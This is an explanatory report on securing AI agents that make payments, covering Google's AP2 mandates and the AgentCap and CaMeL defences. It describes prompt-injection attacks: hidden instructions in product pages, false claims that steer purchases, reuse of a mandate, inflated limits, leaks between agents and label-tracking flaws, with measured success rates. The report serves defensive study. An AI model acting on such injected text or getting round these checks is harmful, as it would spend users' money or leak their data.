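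The most useful change for people who use agents may be a spending limit. The Portugal Brief reports that customers will be able to set a maximum for each transaction or period, separately for each payment method, and that the bank may not change it on its own. A customer could give an agent its own card with a limit of €200 a month, and the bank would enforce that limit whatever the agent attempted. An increase made through an app or by phone takes effect after four hours by default. Customers can shorten this delay or switch it off, but that change takes effect only after the existing delay has passed. If an injected instruction got the agent to raise its own limit, the customer would therefore have some time to notice, provided the bank alerted the customer and not only the agent.

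The regulation also requires a bank to refund a consumer manipulated by a fraudster posing as the bank, if the consumer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and can refuse only if it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. The rule covers a consumer who "was manipulated", and it is unclear whether that includes one whose agent acted on a message forged to look like the bank's. The rule does not cover a forged electricity bill, whether a person or an agent pays it, because the fraudster has not posed as the bank.

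## Signed payment mandates: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Europe requires a payment approval to name the amount and the payee, which is hard to do when the customer is away and the agent has not yet found a seller. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead lets the user sign a set of limits in advance. The agent later signs one purchase, and the shop and the payment companies check it against those limits before any money moves. Each signed document is called a mandate and states what the agent may do for the user. AP2 does not change European law, so a European bank may still have to ask for a new code.

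The first version of AP2, which Google published in September 2025, had three mandates: an intent mandate for the user's conditions, a cart mandate for the exact items and price, and a payment mandate to notify the card network and the card's issuer that an agent was involved. Version 0.2 has two mandates and details how an agent pays while the user is away. Google released it on 28 April 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. At the same time, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups are now turning it into an industry standard.

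### Two mandates, each open or closed

The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the agent shows it to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the payment. Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, such as a maximum price and a list of shops, while a closed mandate fixes one purchase. Users sign the closed mandates directly if they are present, but if they will be away, they sign open mandates and the agent signs the closed ones later.

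The AP2 specification divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and drafts the mandates. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves them. The wallet, called the "credential provider" in the specification, holds the user's card details and releases a payment token that stands in for the card number. The shop sells the goods, and its payment processor collects the money. One company may play several of these roles.

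AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. The trusted surface therefore must not rely on a language model, and every check on a mandate must run in deterministic code, even at a shop that uses its own agent to deal with customers.

The user's approval can become a signature in two ways. An outside issuer can give the user a digital credential, and the user's phone signs with that credential's key. Alternatively, the agent's developer can ask for consent in its own app and sign with its own key. The second way is simpler because the user needs no credential, and the specification's sample mandates use it. But everyone who relies on the signature then has to trust that the developer asked the user and kept the agent from accessing the key.

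### A purchase while the user is away

On Monday 7 December, a user asks an agent to buy running shoes in size 9 from any of three named shops. The total may not exceed $120, and the agent must pay by Friday. The agent drafts both open mandates, the user approves them with a fingerprint on the trusted surface, and the user's phone signs them. On Wednesday the agent finds a suitable pair at Shop B for $109, plus $6 for delivery. Shop B signs a checkout, a document listing the items and the total, and the agent signs closed mandates for $115.

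| Field | What the user signs on Monday (open) | What the agent signs on Wednesday (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | One item from a list of four product numbers | One of those product numbers, in Shop B's checkout |
| Shop | Shop A, Shop B or Shop C | Shop B |
| Amount | At most 12000 cents | 11500 cents |
| Card | Card ending 4242 | Card ending 4242 |
| Payment date | No later than 11 December | 9 December |
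| Agent's key | The agent's public key | A signature from the agent's secret key |
| Links | A hash of the open checkout mandate, inside the open payment mandate | A hash of Shop B's checkout and a hash of the matching open mandate, inside each closed mandate |

The goods belong to the checkout mandate, and the amount, card and date belong to the payment mandate. The shop appears in both.

AP2 has no standard field for a description such as "running shoes, size 9", so the agent has to turn the request into a list of product numbers before the user leaves, in this case four models in the right size. When the agent places the order, the shop's software matches each item to an entry in the mandate and refuses the order if anything is missing or left over. It would refuse an order for two pairs, or for one pair plus insoles the user didn't request. If the shop cannot tell whether an order meets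 the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase.

The specification defines the payment limit in cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which appears to be in dollars. If an agent wrote 120 to mean $120 and the wallet read it as cents, the agent couldn't buy anything over $1.20. If the agent wrote 12000 cents and the wallet read it as dollars, the agent could spend $12,000 instead of $120. The companies involved have to agree on a unit before the limit can protect anyone.

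The agent's key ties the two stages together. Let O be an open mandate and C the closed mandate that the agent later makes from it. O contains the agent's public key, and the user's signature *s*₁ covers all of O. C contains the hash of O, and the agent signs C with its secret key to produce *s*₂. A company that receives both documents runs three tests:

Verify(user's public key, H(O), *s*₁) = yes

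Verify(agent's public key from O, H(C), *s*₂) = yes

hash stored in C = H(O)

It then compares C with every limit in O. If the developer signed for the user, the first test uses the developer's public key.

An open mandate is tied to the agent's key, as a capability token can be, so a thief who copies only the mandate can't use it. A hijacked agent could still request a signature, so the specification suggests putting the key behind ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. It also recommends giving open mandates the shortest practical lifetime. The sample mandates expire after an hour, but the user who wants shoes by Friday needs one that lasts four days and has to accept the risk of misuse during that time.

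### What each company checks and sees

The wallet acts first. It receives the open and closed payment mandates, runs the three tests, and confirms that $115 is within the limit and that the payee, card and date are allowed. It releases a payment token only after these checks pass. If the card network helps create the token, it must check the payment mandates too.

The agent gives the token and the checkout mandates to Shop B. The shop confirms that the hash matches its latest checkout, that it is one of the three named shops and that the shoes are on the list. The shop's processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and sends the charge to the card issuer. AP2 does not require the issuer to check the mandates. The issuer approves or declines the charge under its usual rules. It may receive a signal that an agent was involved, and it may ask the user for further authentication,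 which would require an absent user to come back. Once the payment succeeds or fails, the shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Splitting the purchase into two mandates limits what each company learns. The wallet sees the amount and the payee but not that the purchase is shoes, while the $120 limit is hidden from Shop B, which might otherwise charge $119. AP2 allows a shop to be its own payment processor, which weakens this protection because the processor handles the payment mandate.

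AP2 also hides fields within a mandate, through a technique called selective disclosure. The format comes from the IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft standard for signed credentials. Before signing, the software replaces each value that the agent may later need to hide with a digest,

*d* = H(salt, value),

where the salt is a long random string. The user's list of shops becomes three digests, one each for Shops A, B and C, and the user's signature covers all three. When the agent orders from Shop B, it sends the salt and the name for that shop only. Shop B recomputes the digest, finds it in the signed list and learns nothing about the user's other choices. Without the salt, Shop B could hash the names of its competitors and look for a match. The trusted surface can also add decoy digests to hide how many shops are on the list.

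The agent holds every value and every salt, so selective disclosure hides nothing from it. Under the specification, agents are supposed to reveal only what a recipient needs, but a hijacked agent could reveal more, and the signatures would still verify.

### Three ways the purchase can go wrong

Suppose the only pair left costs $135 with delivery, and a message on the shop's page claims that the user has raised the limit. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for 13500 cents. The wallet compares this with the limit of 12000, returns a signed error and releases no token. The agent could instead write $120 in the payment mandate, and the wallet would accept it because it receives only a hash of the checkout, not the price. But the token would cover only $120 of the $135 order, and the shop or its processor should reject the underpayment.

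The signatures don't prevent a poor purchase. If the agent buys the shoes from Shop B for $115 when Shop A sells the same pair for $89, every check passes. The checks also pass if Shop B refuses returns, because none of AP2's standard limits covers return terms. According to the specification, the limits keep the worst-case harm from a bad choice "strictly bounded". That is a fair description of the money at risk in a single purchase, which cannot exceed $120, but the user can still get a bad deal within that limit.

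A shop can also cause the poor purchase. Shop B's page might falsely state that its $89 model has been discontinued and replaced by a $115 model. If both models are on the user's list, the agent may believe the claim and order the more expensive pair. The signatures do not stop this sale, because Shop B signs an accurate checkout for a real product at its displayed price, and the mandates record it correctly. The limits would stop the page from diverting the payment to a fourth shop or selling the user a model that is not on the list. If the user lists only one model, the shop has much less influence over what the agent buys.

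An agent could get around the spending limit by using the same open mandates twice. It could buy one pair from Shop B for $115 and another from Shop C for $110. Each order is within the limit, and Shop C cannot know about the order at Shop B. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but a compromised agent may ignore that rule. Wallets, networks and processors may refuse the second purchase, though the specification does not require them to. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), a study of similar weaknesses in the earlier version, recommends that the verifier mark each mandate as used and tie it to its original context. The study found that both measures were necessary and added little delay.

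### What security tests found

Researchers have tested AP2 three times with attacks on the agent's choices, none of which involved forging a signature. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on the three-mandate version and asked it for basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, it ranked products sensibly. When the researchers hid instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In ten further trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data through the agent and succeeded twice. These are small samples from one model and one shopping task, and a high ranking does not always lead to a purchase.

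Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2, with fictional users and cards. They placed misleading text in product descriptions and tried three attacks:

- Instructions to look up another user's payment methods succeeded in 90% of 50 trials.
- Instructions to alter the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price, succeeded in 56% of 50 trials.
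- False claims about stock or newer models led the agent to recommend a dearer product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

The researchers had revised the wording of the two instruction attacks over three rounds, starting from success rates of 32% and 14%, so the figures apply to a practised attacker. They also used Google's small Flash-Lite models, as the sample code does. The false claims worked in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials with the 17 Google models tested, depending on the model, but in only 1.2% of trials with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A shopper could therefore benefit a lot from using a more resistant model, but a shop or wallet that accepts orders from many developers' agents cannot count on those agents using one.

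These trials used the sample agent for users who are present, and Google's code leaves the limits in that agent's mandates empty. The researchers separately applied two of AP2's limits, the list of payees and the maximum amount, to orders that shops' false claims had corrupted.

| What the false claim changed | Corrupted orders | What the limits did |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to another payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
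| Raised the price | 534 | A maximum equal to the displayed price rejected all of them |
| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | The maximum amount rejected none of them |
| Chose a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous budget would not |

The results support using open mandates with narrow limits. The comparison did not include AP2's limit on goods, which should also catch an added item if the checkout lists it separately, but would miss an accessory that the shop sells under the same product number as the shoes.

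Louck and colleagues propose further checks that would compare the final order with what the shop displayed. To counter steering, the agent would ask the user before choosing anything more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request. In their tests, this rule flagged all 68 orders that false claims had steered. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product with no stated budget, but none of the eight with one, because a budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount. The user in the shoe example has a budget of $120, so they would get no warning about a switch from the $89 model to the $115 one.

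Louck and colleagues report that Google accepted the payment-method attack as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the attack still worked on the current sample code when they wrote. Google was still reviewing the findings about false claims. The specification already lists bad product choices caused by prompt injection as a threat and relies on the limits to contain the damage, so Google may decide that no fix is needed.

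An attacker can also interfere before the user signs the limits. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment, assuming the operator had added no protections. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system. In one, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The shop claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and a badly configured part of the agent accepts this and drafts an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the payee. The screen presents the higher figure as room for checkout costs, the user approves, and the shop then charges $80 with every signature valid.

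The user in this demonstration could have noticed the $80, but people often approve such screens without reading them closely. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code compare the draft's limit with the one the user originally stated and reject the draft if its limit is higher. The screen should also show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate does not restrict who gets paid.

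Another demonstration concerned fraud checks. In Google's sample code, the agent itself supplies risk information that the wallet and the processor can use to decide whether to ask for extra authentication. A criminal with a stolen card could run an agent that reports low risk. The remedy is to accept risk information only from a source that has signed it and has no stake in the answer, such as the trusted surface.

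### Mandates as evidence in a dispute

After a payment, an investigator can use the mandates and receipts to check the transaction. The investigator recomputes the hash of the shop's checkout, confirms that both closed mandates contain it, and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. The purchase can then be compared with the limits again. If everything matches, the records establish what the user's side signed, what the agent ordered and what the shop promised to deliver.

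These records make some disputes easy to settle. If the user receives size 10 and the product number in the checkout stands for size 9, the shop sent the wrong shoes. If the wallet released a token for $135, it failed to enforce the limit. But if the user complains that the agent chose badly, the same records help the shop, because they show that the user permitted the order. A user who signed broad limits may therefore find it harder to recover money than one who signed nothing.

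The evidence is weaker if the developer's key is used instead of the user's, because the signature then proves only that the developer's system recorded an approval. The user can still argue that the app displayed something else. Aviv and colleagues point out that a mandate for a purchase on an online marketplace may name only the marketplace, even though a seller who appears nowhere in the signed records sets the terms and ships the goods.

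Anyone handling a complaint also has to find the mandates. The shop and the agent hold the checkout mandate, while the wallet, the network and the processor hold the payment mandate. A card issuer that handles the user's complaint may have neither the list of goods nor a quick way to get it. The specification says an automatic lookup would be valuable, but version 0.2 does not define one. It also leaves open how long companies must keep the records and who bears a loss. Card networks' rules, contracts and national law still determine that.

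### How Visa's and Mastercard's systems fit beside AP2

AP2 limits what an agent may buy but leaves shops to decide which agents to deal with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps them decide. The agent's software signs its web requests to the shop, and the shop checks the signature against a public key from a directory of approved agents. The signature covers the shop's address and the page and includes an expiry time and a single-use number, so nobody can reuse the request elsewhere or later. A label shows whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.

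A shop could use this system to admit a known shopping agent while blocking unknown software that copies its prices. The signature identifies the agent but does not show that it is following the user's wishes, and a false claim on a product page can still mislead a recognised agent. Shops would therefore need both systems, one to recognise the agent and one to check its authority. The US banks that blocked outside agents in October 2026 could not rely on Visa's protocol alone to recognise software using a customer's password, because Visa designed it for shops.

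Mastercard's Verifiable Intent overlaps much more with AP2. Mastercard developed it with Google and published it in March 2026. The draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, describes a layered credential format that links the user's identity to the user's instructions, and those instructions to the agent's action. Like AP2, it uses selective disclosure. The two differ mainly in scope. AP2 assigns roles and sets out which company must check which mandate before a payment, while Verifiable Intent provides a record of authority that can accompany a purchase made through AP2 or another protocol.

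Louck and colleagues class Verifiable Intent as proof that is used after a payment and cannot prevent a bad one. Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), describes a wider use, in which a shop could read the record before completing an order and decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. Both descriptions can be right, because the record can help prevent a bad payment only if someone checks it in time. Verifiable Intent can prove only what the user approved, so if the agent misunderstood the request and the user signed the result, the record will contain the misunderstanding.

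Mastercard and Google have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, sees them as the start of a common foundation for agent payments. With a single standard, shops would not have to check the same authority in two formats.

### A spending cap in the ledger itself

With AP2, the $120 limit works only if the wallet or another company checks it. A smart-contract wallet enforces the limit in the same system that records the money. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The user puts digital dollars under the program's control and gives the agent a key that can spend at most $120 in total, only at three addresses and only until Friday. If the agent submits a $135 payment, every computer that processes it applies the same rule and rejects it, so the balance doesn't change.

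Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of agents and blockchains, describe such a rule as a function

P(*a*, *t*, *s*) → allow or deny,

where *a* is the agent, *t* the transaction and *s* the current state of the ledger. The state matters because it can include earlier spending. After the agent pays Shop B $115, only $5 of the allowance remains, so a second order for $110 from Shop C fails. This closes the gap that AP2 leaves when one open mandate supports two purchases, and it does so without a wallet company that remembers the first.

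Because the rule covers only what the ledger records, it can check an address and an amount but not whether the payment is for running shoes or whether the shop ever ships them. A card customer can dispute a charge and have it reversed, whereas a blockchain payment usually stands unless the shop agrees to a refund. Most blockchains are also public, so anyone who links the wallet to the user can see which shops were paid and how much, which is the kind of exposure AP2's selective disclosure is designed to avoid.

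Errors in the program are another risk. Xia and colleagues cite research showing that using two Ethereum standards for programmable accounts, ERC-4337 and EIP-7702, together creates new lines of attack. They also report that creating a basic wallet under ERC-4337 uses about 18 times as much paid computation as an ordinary transfer. That expense is high for a single purchase but less of a burden for an agent that pays every day. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents have reached final status.

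Users can combine the two approaches. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported at the launch that Google had released an extension connecting AP2 to x402, a payment standard for crypto wallets. The mandates could then specify the shoes and the shops, while a smart contract enforced the total.

### How much of this is in use

There is little evidence that shoppers use AP2. Aviv and colleagues looked for a complete public deployment in 2026, either a commercial service or a prototype, and found none. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol, so they had to build a test system. Their paper dates from August, and private trials may exist, but the security results above all come from sample code and laboratories. Nobody has published figures on how often AP2's limits stop a bad purchase by a real customer.

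Lists of supporters don't show how much a payment system is used. Mastercard's announcement of Verifiable Intent includes statements from eight companies, among them Google, Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay. The companies welcome the idea, and some describe plans to integrate it, but none reports a number of purchases. Mastercard had not yet added Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay, its own service for agent payments, though Fourez promised to do so "in the coming months".

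Agents do make real payments without AP2's mandates. In early March 2026, three days before that announcement, the Spanish bank Santander completed a live payment by an AI agent through Agent Pay, which shows that existing card systems can carry an agent's purchase. Shops and banks can therefore start accepting agents before they can check what users authorised. A shop that already receives such orders has less reason to pay for the extra checks until disputes or fraud make them worthwhile.

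## Two research designs that check each tool call: AgentCap and CaMeL

AP2's mandates cover purchases, but an agent may also read mail, open files and send messages, and a prompt injection can make it misuse any of these tools. AgentCap and CaMeL are research designs that check every tool call before it runs. AgentCap lets the model read untrusted text, then requires a signed, short-lived permission for each action the model requests. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work and tracks where each piece of data came from.

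### A signed permission for each action

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, it must also declare a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine compares the request with rules the developer wrote in advance. If the request passes, the engine issues a capability token, which a gateway checks before forwarding the call to the tool.

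A token for paying an electricity bill might contain the following fields. The purpose, the 30-second lifetime and the limit of one call come from the paper's sample banking policy.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | 7f31 |
| Agent | Household assistant |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | Transfers from the bank account |
| Declared purpose | Pay a bill |
| Session | The customer's current session |
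| Trust score at issue | 0.80 |
| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | A valid token for reading the balance |
| Exclusion groups | Financial writes |
| Audit reference | The record of the decision to issue this token |

The engine issues the token only if the request passes seven tests. The agent must not be in quarantine, the tool must be in the developer's catalogue, and the policy must allow the declared purpose for that tool. The agent must also have a high enough trust score. It needs a valid token for each prerequisite, so in this example it has to read the balance before it can pay. The new token must not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions. For example, a policy can stop an agent from holding permission both to read customer records and to send outside email in the same session.

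The remaining test checks the source of sensitive values, such as the payee. AgentCap records which values came from the user's request and other trusted fields, and which came from untrusted text such as an email. The engine blocks a payment if the payee's account number appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the user typed the same number. The declared purpose offers less protection, because the model supplies it and a hijacked model can give a false one.

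The engine signs the token with Ed25519, a widely used digital signature scheme, and the gateway can verify the signature without contacting the engine. The gateway also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked and that some of its call budget remains. The agent presenting the token, the requested action and the requested resource must all match those specified in the token.

The token contains neither the payee nor the amount. The engine checks the payee before issuing the token, so the design relies on AgentCap's software to forward the same call the engine approved. The call budget counts requests, not money, and the policy language has no field for a maximum amount. A bank that used AgentCap would still need its own limit on transfer amounts.

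### Trust scores

Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal result raises the score *t* to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*). A refusal, or an action that the surrounding system flags as abnormal, lowers it to 0.7*t*. Three such reductions in a row take the starting score to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. Under the default settings, the agent loses permission to change anything after the second reduction, and all its permissions after the third.

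The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, so a single refusal blocks new payments, and an agent at 0.56 would need 79 normal results to reach 0.8 again. This slow recovery is useful against a hijacked agent that keeps probing for gaps in the policy, but an attacker could also disable an agent by planting text that provokes three refusals.

### Passing permission down a chain

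An agent can pass some of its authority to another agent in the same session if the policy allows it. Suppose the first agent's token permits action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, expiry time *e* and remaining depth *d*, which limits how many more times agents can pass the permission on. The second agent's token, with values *a*′, *r*′, *b*′, *e*′ and *d*′, must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

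For example, a company's coordinating agent has permission to read invoices. It passes part of this permission to an accounts agent, which passes part of that to a tax agent.

| Token | Action and resource | Calls | Expiry | Remaining depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine to coordinator | Read invoices | 20 | 10:10 | 2 | Valid |
| Coordinator to accounts agent | Read invoices | 8 | 10:05 | 1 | Valid |
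| Accounts agent to tax agent | Read invoices | 3 | 10:05 | 0 | Valid |
| Accounts agent to tax agent, larger request | Read invoices | 12 | 10:05 | 0 | Refused, because 12 is more than 8 |

AgentCap refuses the larger request even though the coordinator could make 20 calls, because the accounts agent cannot pass on more than it has. The tax agent cannot pass on its permission at all, because the next depth would have to be below zero. Each agent signs the token it passes on, and the gateway checks the whole chain. Revoking one token also disables every token derived from it.

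The rule has two weaknesses. Like the budgets in the Paris trip, it does not cap the total that one parent gives out, so the accounts agent could give two others eight calls each. The shared record that Zhou and Zhang describe would fix this. The rule also requires the action and resource to stay the same, so an agent that can read all invoices cannot pass on permission to read only those from March. The policy engine would have to issue a separate, narrower token.

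### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, and 949 test cases that pair these tasks with injected instructions. InjecAgent has 1,054 attack cases. They compared AgentCap with a baseline of the same agent without it.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
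|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. It added little delay, since issuing a token took about 0.07 milliseconds and checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to respond.

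Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls cannot catch. Others changed a value the policy did not protect, and the rest supplied a value through a field the policy had not marked as untrusted. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, so its score of zero must be partly due to the model's own resistance.

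On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap stopped about as many attacks as Progent, the earlier program that checks tool calls against written rules. Under attack, agents completed 74.9% of tasks with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. The comparison favours AgentCap, because a model wrote Progent's rules during the tests, while Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao prepared AgentCap's beforehand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own tasks. A company rarely knows in advance everything its customers will ask for. Each test ran only once, and none used attacks adapted to AgentCap's rules.

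### How CaMeL handles an account number from an email

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier idea of splitting the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the steps, but never receives untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that with this split alone, an attacker cannot change the plan but can still corrupt a value in it, such as the address to which the agent sends a document.

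CaMeL closes this gap by labelling the values. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber $340, using the account number in the plumber's latest email. The privileged model turns the request into a short program:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="plumber")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=340)
```

An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, attaches a label to each value. The email's label records where the email came from and who may read it, in this case the user and the plumber. The quarantined model extracts the account number from the email, so the number inherits the email's label. The amount came from the user, so it has a different label.

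Now suppose a thief has forged the email to include the thief's account number and an instruction to send another $5,000. The extra instruction has no effect, because the privileged model never reads it and the quarantined model cannot send money. But the false account number reaches the third line of the program. Before running that line, the interpreter checks the number's label against the policy for transfers, which might require the recipient to come from the user or from a list of saved payees. An account number from an email meets neither condition, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

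The label would be the same if the email were genuine, so CaMeL also interrupts legitimate payments to new payees. A user who approves the fraudulent payment without phoning the plumber still loses $340.

The interpreter checks the list of permitted readers before data leaves the system. If the plan forwarded the plumber's email to an accountant who was not on the list, the interpreter could block the message or ask the user.

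AgentCap would also refuse the forged transfer, because the account number appears only in untrusted text. Its model would have read the thief's instruction, though, and might then misuse other tools in ways the policy allows. But a model that reads the email can also respond to unexpected content, such as a discount from the plumber, whereas CaMeL's planner has to anticipate such cases before it sees any data.

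### Security and lost tasks in CaMeL's tests

CaMeL's original evaluation used AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, reprint its published results for GPT-4o because they could not fully reproduce them. In those results, no attack succeeded, and CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks when there was no attack. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own runs, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0%, but 57.7% of attacks succeeded. Two simpler defences stopped fewer attacks than CaMeL did. Repeating the user's request after each tool result let 27.8% through, and limiting the agent to tools that suit the task let through 6.8%. CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much model input and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent, and model providers charge for both.

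A score of zero on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a design guarantees protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also scored zero by having a model remove suspicious text from tool results, and their agent completed 74.1% of tasks. An attacker might well fool such a filter, and the researchers conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

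Two groups have since rerun CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran an adapted version of the released code on all of AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each on two models, with and without CaMeL's policy checks.

| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed in the comparison | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
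|---|---|---|---|
| Published GPT-4o results | 53.6% | 83.0% with no defence | 0% |
| Rerun in *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw | 0 of 629 |
| Banking rerun by Garby and colleagues | 18 of 48 with each model | 32 and 34 of 48 with policy checks off | 0 of 588 completed runs |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL has "comparable task performance" to undefended agents, but neither rerun supports this with the policies on. In the banking tests, only five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off, because most attacks needed a tool that the fixed plan never called. The checks therefore stopped few attacks while preventing the agent from completing many tasks. This does not show that a bank can do without them, since the benchmark's attackers did not specifically target the values that the checks protect.

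*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL's plan separation but no policies. This setup reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so developers must describe the format of each output in advance.

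CaMeL adds more overhead for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to 17 desktop tasks. The models' output grew about 35-fold, and the runs cost $5.40 in total. Adding a check for manipulated web pages raised the total to $11.57.

### Gaps between agents and between labels

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The instruction never reached the coordinator's planner, but the planner's program copied the database summary into a written request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent emailed the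 data to the outsider.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the written request. Those values are sent separately, and the receiving planner can refer to them by name without reading them. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Switching from CaMeL to multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

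Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program sets a marker called "rich" to true, and changes it to false only if the secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter does not label the marker as secret. If a later line sends an email only when "rich" is true, sending the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker cannot write the plan directly, so they could exploit this error only if the planner happened to produce such code. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text removed the value's untrusted label, an error that ordinary plans could trigger.

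Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose label tracking they proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their agent's planner can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable, but only before it sees the data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No system of labels can prevent this without also blocking the same task when the file is genuine.

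CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that a developer can write rules about a whole run. For example, a rule could require every payment to end in either a confirmation or a cancellation.

### What both guarantees assume

Both designs enforce a policy that somebody has to write, and they enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. Suppose a company marks its supplier database as trusted, but suppliers can edit their own bank details in it. A thief who takes over a supplier's account can redirect payments, and every check will pass. AgentCap includes an analyser that looks for contradictions in the policy before deployment. In a sample customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the prerequisites for that action conflicted with the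 forbidden combinations. But the analyser cannot detect a mistake like the one above, where the company has trusted the wrong database.

CaMeL puts some of this work on users, who may have to set policies and approve exceptions. Its designers acknowledge this burden, and Willison worries that people who see constant approval requests will start agreeing to everything. This matters in the payment to the plumber, where the user's answer is the last protection against the forged account number.

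Both designs also work only if every action passes through the check. They cannot stop a payment that reaches the bank by another route, such as a web browser. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that attackers cannot bypass the gateway, tamper with its software or steal its keys. A company would have to make sure this holds for each tool, for instance by keeping its bank credentials only on the gateway.

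### Permissions that shrink when the evidence lapses

AgentCap's trust score falls when an agent misbehaves, but an agent can become unsafe without misbehaving. For example, a trading agent that performed well in calm markets may not be safe in a crash. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to the evidence that justifies them.

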